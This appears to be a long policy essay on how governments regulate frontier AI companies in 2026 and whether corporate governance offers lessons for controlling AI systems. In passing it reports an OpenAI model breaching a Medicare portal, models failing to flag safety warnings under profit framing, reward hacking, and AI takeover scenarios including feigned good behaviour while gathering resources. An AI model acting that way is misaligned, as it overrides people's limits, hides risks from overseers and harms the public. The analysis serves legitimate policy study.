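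They also do not measure how much people care. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 Americans about 39 issues, AI had gained more importance than any other but still ranked 29th, Rogelberg reported in June. Data centres are different because they are local and visible and may raise electricity bills. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans said they would oppose one in their area. A politician who agrees to weaken the testing requirements in a safety bill probably runs much less risk than one who sides with a data centre, which the neighbours can be expected to notice, even though most voters would disagree with weakening the bill if they heard about it.

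## What governments have done about AI companies

By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws on frontier AI companies, and the US government had shut one of them out of federal work in one afternoon. But officials still got most of their knowledge of frontier models from the companies, and no government appears to have fined a company under the new laws.

### What officials can find out

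On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company's review found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, but Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model had opened non-public files as well as public ones. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

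The Australian government apparently learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, whose model had carried it out. The public found out two weeks later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

A reporting law might not have helped. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurt nobody probably falls outside it, and any report would have gone to California rather than Australia. This is a serious gap because a harmless incident lets officials learn about a danger before it kills anyone, whereas the 1938 drug law came only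 after people had died.

Several governments run institutes that test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30, and the United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both rely on the companies' cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but these are also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company can decline a voluntary test or leave out the models it uses only internally. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine a company that refuses.

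Governments also learn about AI models as customers. The US Defense Department and its cloud suppliers run their own tests on each new Claude model before the department approves it for use. Anthropic also briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity, before letting anyone outside the company use it.

The closest outside access to an AI company that is publicly known belongs to a private group. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like its own employees have. METR decides what to publish, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. When METR reported the next month on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. OpenAI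 made agreements with four outside groups in November, and it can also redact confidential information.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. A bank examiner, however, works for a government agency that can close the bank, and has the legal power to demand records. METR has only the access that Anthropic agrees to give it. The arrangement still produces knowledge that a government could use, but it would be more useful if a law guaranteed METR's access.

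### Laws on frontier models

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, report on each new model they release, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

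SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety plan, follow it and not lie about the risks, but it doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company with a weak plan complies if it follows the plan and describes it honestly. The compute threshold leaves another gap, since a developer that builds an equally dangerous model with less compute falls outside the law's definition.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's closely. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to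 $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and creates a state office to oversee developers.

The ban was the most important provision removed, because it would have let New York judge the model as well as the paperwork. Companies had lobbied against the bill, so its history fits part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. There was also a public-interest case for the change, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to define when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, and companies can follow matching rules in two states more easily than different ones.

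The EU's AI Act goes further. Companies that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a power to stop a frontier model.

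The EU postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as choosing whom to hire or lend to. These rules were due in August 2026 but were moved to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. In July 2025, dozens of European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission said it postponed the rules because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was true. The duties on frontier models kept their original timetable, so the delay is weak evidence that frontier companies can block the Act.

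### The fight over preemption

In the United States, the AI industry's allies have tried to remove the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate took the ban out in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach a ban to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed.

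President Trump then acted alone, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

The most serious proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish safety plans like those California requires, covering the theft of models and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1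 million a day. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and noted that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Supporters of a single standard argue that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules on how to build it would add cost without adding safety. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. The cigarette law of 1965 partly supports Carson's worry, because it was a weak federal rule that blocked stronger state ones. But preemption is harmful only if the federal rule is weaker than what the states would have done. A federal law with inspectors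 and the power to delay dangerous models would protect people better than the current state laws, even if it overrode all of them.

Congress had not passed the draft by early December. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). But according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

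Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that their bills would still have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hopes for a modest compromise. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the differences between states to disappear.

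Legislative deadlock now favours AI regulation more than it did in 2024. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that defenders of existing policy have an advantage, which used to help companies that wanted no rules. California and New York now have AI laws, so anyone who wants to override them has to get a bill through every stage of the legislative process.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC has begun to use its general consumer protection powers on AI companies. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, about two weeks after announcing that it was investigating them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding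 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies also received demands for testimony.

A subpoena gathers information, and the FTC had not announced any finding that either company broke the law. Its authority over unfair or deceptive practices fits some AI risks better than others. Deception is easy to allege when a company advertises safeguards it doesn't have and much harder when it makes no promises, so an agency that relied on deception alone would give companies a reason to publish less about safety. Laws such as SB 53 reduce that problem by requiring companies to publish safety information.

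The maximum penalties in the new laws and the House draft differ greatly. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The House draft's $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a year, or about half a percent of annual revenue at that rate. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. Only the European penalty is large enough to change a decision about a major model on cost alone, though small fines can still matter if they bring bad publicity or lead to lawsuits.

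Older laws have had more effect so far. In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Both cases show that courts and agencies can make frontier companies obey general law, although in both the wrong had already happened.

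### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The harshest action any democratic government has taken against a frontier AI company began as a contract dispute. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

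The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March and was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

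The government argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It also argued that AI models are unpredictable, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the department could no longer trust the company. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

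The courts disagreed. Anthropic had sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She found that Anthropic had no technical means to see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. She also found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and noted that the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. A day after signing the designation, the department was still exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic, and an official wrote that "we are very close here".

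In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. It also accepted that the department had acted because it considered a contract term essential, not because of the company's support for regulation. The majority referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

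Judge Lin's findings answer part of that worry. One of the refusals the government relied on happened at a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed it. But a model can also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, without anyone at the company intervening, so the department had reason to care about Anthropic's choices. That concern would justify buying from another company, but it is a much weaker justification for telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

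On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless a higher court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

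The boycott threatened Anthropic more than the loss of its $200 million contract, which was worth about one day of the company's revenue in the autumn of 2026. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing and also work for the military, so Anthropic might have lost that computing if the government had enforced Hegseth's words literally. A state can therefore do great damage to a frontier AI company through its suppliers, even when the company hardly needs the state's money.

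This is strong evidence of state power but much weaker evidence of democratic control. Hegseth contrasted the president and the American people with "unelected tech executives", and voters indeed cannot remove Anthropic's managers. If a company could switch off an army's software to stop a war it disliked, an elected government would be right to object. A company has far less power than that when it declines to sell a product for two purposes and the buyer has other suppliers.

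Democratic control also requires that legislators can make the rules, that the rules apply to all companies alike, and that courts can check how officials use them. Congress had not decided whether the military should use AI in either of the disputed ways. The executive made the demand in private, chose the penalty and, according to Lin's findings, used it to make an example of a critic. It was also trying to remove safety restrictions. A government strong enough to do this could force companies to be either more or less careful.

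The FTC's investigation raises a similar doubt on a smaller scale. Anthropic had told investors to expect more government scrutiny than other companies, and Curi thought the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm this. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, which counts against the suspicion that the agency is simply continuing the feud. If the agency finds violations, how it treats the two companies will be better evidence of its motives.

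### Governments as customers

The government called Anthropic a danger but also found it useful. Trump's order gave departments that relied on Claude six months to replace it. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, and White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it.

Many agencies had nonetheless switched Claude off within days. In 2026 a government could replace one company's chatbot with another's quite easily, at least for office work. Leaving a cloud provider, which stores an agency's data and runs its software, is harder. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the country's cloud market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A regulator can still fine one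 of these companies while keeping its records on that company's servers, but the government cannot credibly threaten to stop buying from the company at short notice.

A government can also use its contracts to set rules without new legislation. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. A different defence secretary could use the same method to require independent safety tests or quick reporting of incidents. Such a rule would apply only to companies that wanted the contracts, and the next secretary could drop it just as easily.

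### When companies ask for rules

AI companies sometimes ask to be regulated. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

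Stigler's theory gives reason to be suspicious when a company supports regulation, because established companies can gain from rules that keep out new competitors. SB 53 is a poor example of such rules, since most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly all start-ups. Anthropic did have another reason to endorse the law, which mostly required things the company was already doing and made its competitors do them too. The public may still have gained, because a company cannot drop a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise.

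Amodei has also asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that rival companies can discuss safety. An agreement to slow down AI development could count as an illegal restriction of competition. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of a deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of safety discussions with rivals.

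Antitrust officials have good reason to be wary of agreements between AI companies to cancel new models. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to stop their customers from leaving for the other three. If all four cancel, the customers have nowhere better to go and the companies save $40 billion in total. They would want that agreement even if the new models were perfectly safe, so an outsider could not tell from the agreement whether they were worried about a catastrophe or about their costs. But a company that is sincerely worried will not stop alone, because it would lose customers to the other three.

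A waiver could partly separate the two motives. It could let companies share test results and reports of dangerous behaviour, but not prices or ordinary business plans, and require officials to attend their meetings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent, as it lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The House draft would extend that law to 2035. Altman has replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

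Antitrust guidance is probably enough to let companies share test results, since sharing them reduces competition very little. An agreement to delay powerful models is much riskier for the companies, and officials would have to decide how long the delay should last and who could check it. Congress could remove the antitrust risk by ordering the delay itself, because companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying a federal statute. Competitors can also generally lobby together for such a statute.

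## Arguments from corporations to AI

The record of governing corporations applies directly to AI companies, but it applies to AI systems only if they resemble corporations in the ways that matter. People have drawn opposite lessons from the likeness. The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that democracies do not hold private economic power to account now and so will not hold AI to account. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that corporations are powerful, pursue goals of their own and still have not destroyed humanity. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

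### Voters and owners

Veitch's argument about democracy runs roughly as follows:

1. Democratic states hold free elections and still have extreme inequalities of wealth and influence. Large technology companies, for example, lawfully avoid tax on much of their profit.
2. This is how such states are designed to work, because their constitutions protect private property from the voters. Veitch quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that "American voters were powerless against owners".
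3. The power of AI is growing out of the same companies and the same property rights.
4. It is therefore "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to keep that power in check.

The weak point in Veitch's argument is the phrase "hold to account", which can mean stopping owners from getting rich or stopping companies from doing harm. His evidence about tax and inequality concerns wealth, and the historical record partly supports him there. Rockefeller's fortune roughly tripled after the government broke up Standard Oil, and the owners of the leaded petrol companies mostly kept their profits. But a safety rule has to change what a company does, and democracies have managed that without abolishing private property. Since 1938, for example, American drug companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine.

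To reach his conclusion, Veitch has to assume that such laws were too minor to count or never touched real economic power. Both assumptions are hard to believe of a licence that decides whether a company may sell its main product. The record fits much better with the weaker premise that democracies usually restrain companies late and incompletely. That premise supports the weaker conclusion that democracies will probably restrain AI the same way.

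Veitch considers the objection that laws can change. In England, for example, a husband could legally rape his wife until the 1990s. He replies that a similar change for AI would mean giving up the property rights and legal personality on which a capitalist economy rests, but he doesn't show why. The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a frontier model from the market, and Europe did not have to abolish private property to give it that power.

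Veitch also makes an argument that does not depend on history. Law guides behaviour by threatening punishment, but nobody can jail an AI agent, and it has no fear or loyalty that a government could exploit. Veitch compares applying the law to such a system with reading a criminal statute to a horse. Because an AI agent can also move or multiply very quickly, he concludes that even an authoritarian state could not control it.

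The comparison with horses weakens Veitch's argument, because the law governs horses by making their owners pay for the damage. Nobody can jail a corporation either, so courts make it pay or punish its managers. A developer that fears a large fine can retrain its model or switch it off, even if fines can't deter the model itself. Veitch's argument succeeds only if the developer has lost control of the system, or if no identifiable person or company ever controlled it.

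In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) makes a different pessimistic comparison. He borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and says we have given them one overriding command, to increase profit. Executives are supposed to restrain the company, but their pay in shares and options gives them the same goal. His example is Purdue Pharma, which persuaded regulators to limit the risk warnings on its opioid OxyContin. O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit their owners' objectives.

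An experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gives this some support. It tested how language models judged documents that might contain a safety warning. When the instructions included one sentence naming profitability as the main objective, the models more often failed to flag borderline warnings, although nobody had told them to discount risk. Milder wording such as "sound business judgment" had a similar effect. The test used a simplified company and one document per trial, and the effect appeared only in borderline cases. But those are the cases in which an employee's judgement matters most, and a company that used such a model to screen reports might never learn of the warnings it had missed.

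O'Reilly wants governments to register powerful models and require regular audits of them, as they do for public companies' accounts. He does not conclude that control is hopeless, so even people who agree that corporations behave like badly aligned machines can disagree about whether the usual remedies would work on AI.

### An argument that proves too much

Grace's target is the basic case for expecting an AI catastrophe. To test it, she puts corporations in the place of AI systems:

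1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and an agent whose choices conflict with one another has a reason to make them more consistent.
2. If people build goal-directed, superhuman corporations, the outcomes those corporations want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
   - Good goals are hard to find. Most goals give an agent a reason to control everything, and values only slightly different from ours might produce a future with almost nothing we care about.
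   - Terrible goals that are useful for a while are easy to find. One example is "maximize company revenue".
   - Even if people agreed on a good goal, nobody knows a procedure for giving a corporation exactly that goal.
3. If most of these corporations have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. A corporation might destroy humanity quickly, using technology or strategy far beyond ours. Or corporations might gradually take control, because their greater intelligence lets them gather more power and resources than people can.

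Grace admits that a couple of the original reasons, such as one about how machine learning produces goals, do not apply to corporations, but she does not think the argument depends on them. The rewritten version describes real problems with corporations, yet few people think corporations will end the human race. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it is not enough to establish the conclusion about AI.

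Grace's argument is weaker than the hopeful precedent argument because it removes one reason to expect disaster without giving a reason to expect control. In 2022, she thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

Her comparison is plausible. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that a corporation meets a standard AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, since it solves problems and decides how best to achieve its goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats organised groups and AI systems as examples of a similar phenomenon, because it can make sense to explain the behaviour of both as the choices of an agent.

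Corporations and AI both raise the problem of getting an agent to do what someone else wants. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who considers AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Shareholders want managers to serve them, but managers know more and have interests of their own. Shareholders may therefore tie managers' pay to the share price, but managers may then learn to raise the price without improving the company.

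AI developers face the same difficulty when they reward a model for a score that only approximates what they want. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites experiments by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt in which more capable agents often earned a higher score while doing worse at the real task. This is a reason for caution about Grace's comparison, because a flawed goal that does tolerable damage when a corporation pursues it might do much more when a more capable AI pursues it.

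Her claim that corporations remain under control also needs qualifying, as she partly acknowledges by adding "for some definition of 'under control'". Corporations have not taken over the world, but the East India Company took control of Bengal, where the inhabitants could not remove it, and it controlled a large part of the world for a century.

### Governments and employees

One reply to Grace is that she should have looked at governments, not corporations, to see what happens when a human organisation becomes extremely powerful. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and governments have a worse record. Some have killed millions of people, and several have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them.

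Companies may also look fairly safe because governments are more powerful than they are. No large state would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and a company that began to rival the state would probably meet resistance long before it succeeded. If government power explains why corporations behave well, their good behaviour is reassuring about AI systems only while governments remain stronger than those systems.

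This reply makes the comparison less comforting, but it does not fix the argument that Grace criticized. If "government" replaced "corporation" in her version, the conclusion would still be too strong, because no government has destroyed humanity or taken over the world. The record of governments suggests a serious risk of disaster, which rival states and internal opposition usually limit to some extent.

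Another reply is that companies consist of people. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the Basic AI risk case*, a repost of Grace's article, pointed out that employees' incentives often conflict, and increasingly so as a company grows and adds layers of management. The commenter added that people inside a company can usually stop it from doing anything too objectionable. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or quit.

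The case histories show how limited this protection is. Tobacco company staff kept selling cigarettes for decades after company scientists learned of the danger. People go along with harm more easily when it is slow, statistical and far away. O'Reilly's point about pay also applies, since an employee who owns shares loses money by objecting.

Human extinction would kill a corporation's employees and their families too. A manager may accept a product that shortens strangers' lives but would be very unlikely to approve a plan that killed everyone. The fact that corporations are made up of people is therefore a much better explanation for why they have not tried to wipe out humanity than for how they ordinarily behave. An AI system that could act without human help would lack this safeguard unless its developers had managed to give it similar concerns.

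### Whether corporations are superintelligent

The most common reply is that corporations are not intelligent enough for the comparison to hold. But Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, argues that superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies and corporations, according to Columbia University's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025). The disagreement depends largely on how "superintelligence" is defined.

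Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, uses a demanding standard called efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It might misjudge the number of atoms in a star, but you would have no reason to expect its estimate to be too high rather than too low. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better way for it to get what it wants. If *a* is the strategy it chooses and *U* measures how well an outcome satisfies its preferences, then

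*E*[*U*(*a*)] ≥ *E*[*U*(*s*)]

for every strategy *s* that you could suggest, where *E* stands for the expected value. A modern chess program is like this for an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks foolish, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

A company may persist for years in a mistake that many investors can see, and its share price may jump when it finally dismisses the chief executive. Short-term share prices are much closer to efficient than companies are, because anyone who spots a predictable error in a price can make money by correcting it, while outsiders usually have no way to change a company's bad strategy.

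Corporations therefore fail Yudkowsky's test, but the comparison may still be useful. A commenter on Arbital objected that efficiency is enough to make an agent extraordinary but is not necessary for most of the effects people worry about. A system could be much better than humans at hacking and persuasion while still making mistakes that a person could point out. Ethyl helped put lead into the blood of most of the country's children, although it was not efficient either.

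The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence can think in ways that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can think in ways that other animals cannot.

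Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves that term for something far beyond today's organisations. The educational site AISafety.info notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. These jobs can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

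Hiring more people helps little with problems that depend on the quality of the best single idea. Suppose the quality of each person's best idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A company that asks ten people and picks the best idea can expect a quality of about 123. With 100 people it can expect 138, with 1,000 people 149, and with 10,000 people 158. One person whose ideas averaged 170 would usually have a better idea than the best from all 10,000.

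Even this overestimates the company, because it assumes that colleagues think independently and managers always recognise the best idea. A company choosing moves by committee would probably have rejected a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator at first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best moves of the game.

Large groups can perform better than their average member. In 2025, more than 143,000 people playing together as one side drew with the world's top-ranked chess player (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Garry Kasparov had beaten a similar team in 1999. The draw is impressive, but it still puts the group at roughly the level of one very good human.

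Companies can also do a great deal in a year, but they can't react quickly. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates this with a shoplifter stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than anyone else could. The company's extra intelligence went into the training and procedures, which may have taken months to plan. This slowness gives governments, which are also slow, a chance to keep up.

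### What the replies add to the case for alarm

Grace anticipated most of these replies. She accepts that corporations may be safer because they consist of humans, are not smart enough or are not coherent enough. But she writes that, if so, "the original argument needs to make reference to these things", so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. It doesn't help to claim that any capable agent with the wrong goals will take over, and then explain each exception only after somebody points it out.

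People who worry about AI can meet this demand by changing the third step. In the revised version, people keep building more capable AI because they want it to do harder things, until AI systems could overpower humanity even if it used all its governments, companies and tools. By then the systems no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse, and neither humans nor rival AI systems stop them. Corporations do not fit this description because they are limited by how many people they can employ and how badly those people coordinate.

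The revision answers Grace, because her substitution no longer works, but it also makes the argument harder to prove. The original seemed to need only general facts about goals and intelligence, while the new version depends on predictions about particular abilities and how people will respond to them. Grace's article gives reasons to doubt some of these predictions. Humans will have AI tools of their own, so the ability needed to overpower them will keep rising. AI systems may also lack the money, legal rights and trust that help people and companies gain power.

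If each of the three new conditions has an 80% chance of being true given the previous ones, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. That would be alarming, but far from certain. Other routes to disaster would raise the total, while giving each condition a 30% chance would bring the figure for all three below 3%. We can't use the corporate record to determine which numbers are right, because no corporation has ever met the conditions.

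The replies also limit the hopeful argument from precedent. If states could control corporations largely because corporations were slow and full of people, the record is a good guide to governing AI companies, which are still full of people. But it is a guide to governing AI systems only as long as companies control those systems and states can control the companies.

### Copies, legal standing and visibility

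Growing a company takes time because it cannot copy its experienced staff, whereas an AI developer can copy a trained model exactly and run as many copies as it has computers for. Bostrom notes that copies could share the same goals, which would let them cooperate better than employees do. Copying can also help regulators, because a test of one model is informative about its identical copies, much as FDA approval of a drug covers every pill made to the same formula. A developer can simultaneously correct all the copies it runs, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

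Veitch notes that AI systems, unlike corporations, have no legal personality. This makes it harder for them to build up wealth openly, but it also leaves courts with nothing to take from the systems themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents inside company-like entities called A-corps, whose assets a court could confiscate. One danger is that an AI might behave well while it gathered resources, then turn against people once it was strong enough. The paper answers that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways.

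The threat of confiscation would work only on an AI that still needed its assets and could not hide them. Making the owner liable is simpler and does not require giving the system any rights. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that AI can take part in commerce without new legal personality and warns that limited liability already encourages companies to take risks at other people's expense.

*From Slaves to Synths?* also observes that a corporation's decisions can be traced to people, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. An investigator can read a manager's emails and question the manager under oath. But an investigator can run an AI model through the same decision a thousand times, with small changes, to see what affects the result, which is impossible with a board of directors. Officials may therefore learn more about what a model tends to do than they could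 about a company, but less about why.

The table sets out how each feature bears on the hopeful and pessimistic precedent arguments.

| Feature | Corporations | AI systems | Which inference it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect goals (shared) | Pursue profit, which only partly matches the public interest | Pursue a training score that only partly matches what developers want | Hopeful, since this flaw alone has not made corporations catastrophic, but less so as AI becomes more capable |
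| Speed (not shared) | Decide no faster than their managers | Can act much faster than officials can respond | Pessimistic |
| Copying (not shared) | Have to hire and train people to grow | Can run as many exact copies as there is computing power for | Hopeful while the developer holds every copy, pessimistic once copies escape or thieves take them |
| Dependence on people (partly shared) | Cannot act without employees, who may refuse or leak | Still need people for chips, electricity and repairs, but advanced AI may need them less | Hopeful for AI companies and current systems, pessimistic for advanced AI |
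| Legal standing (not shared) | Can own property, face lawsuits and pay fines | Have no legal personality, so an owner has to answer for them | Hopeful while an owner controls the system, pessimistic if nobody does |
| Visibility (partly shared) | Leave records and witnesses, and have motives that people understand | Allow repeated tests, but often for reasons nobody can explain | Hopeful for predicting behaviour in tested situations, pessimistic for new ones |

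## Why advanced AI could be harder to govern than corporations

Governments had more than one chance to control most of the companies in the case histories. Britain needed several attempts to control the East India Company, and the US government broke up AT&T only after a second lawsuit. The delays did harm, but a later government could take up the problem where an earlier one had left it.

Democracies might not get later chances to bring advanced AI under control. Laws could fall too far behind the technology, some steps in AI development may be impossible to reverse, and states may come to depend less on their citizens and more on a few companies. Some of this is already visible, but much of it is a forecast on which experts disagree.

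### The arithmetic of lag

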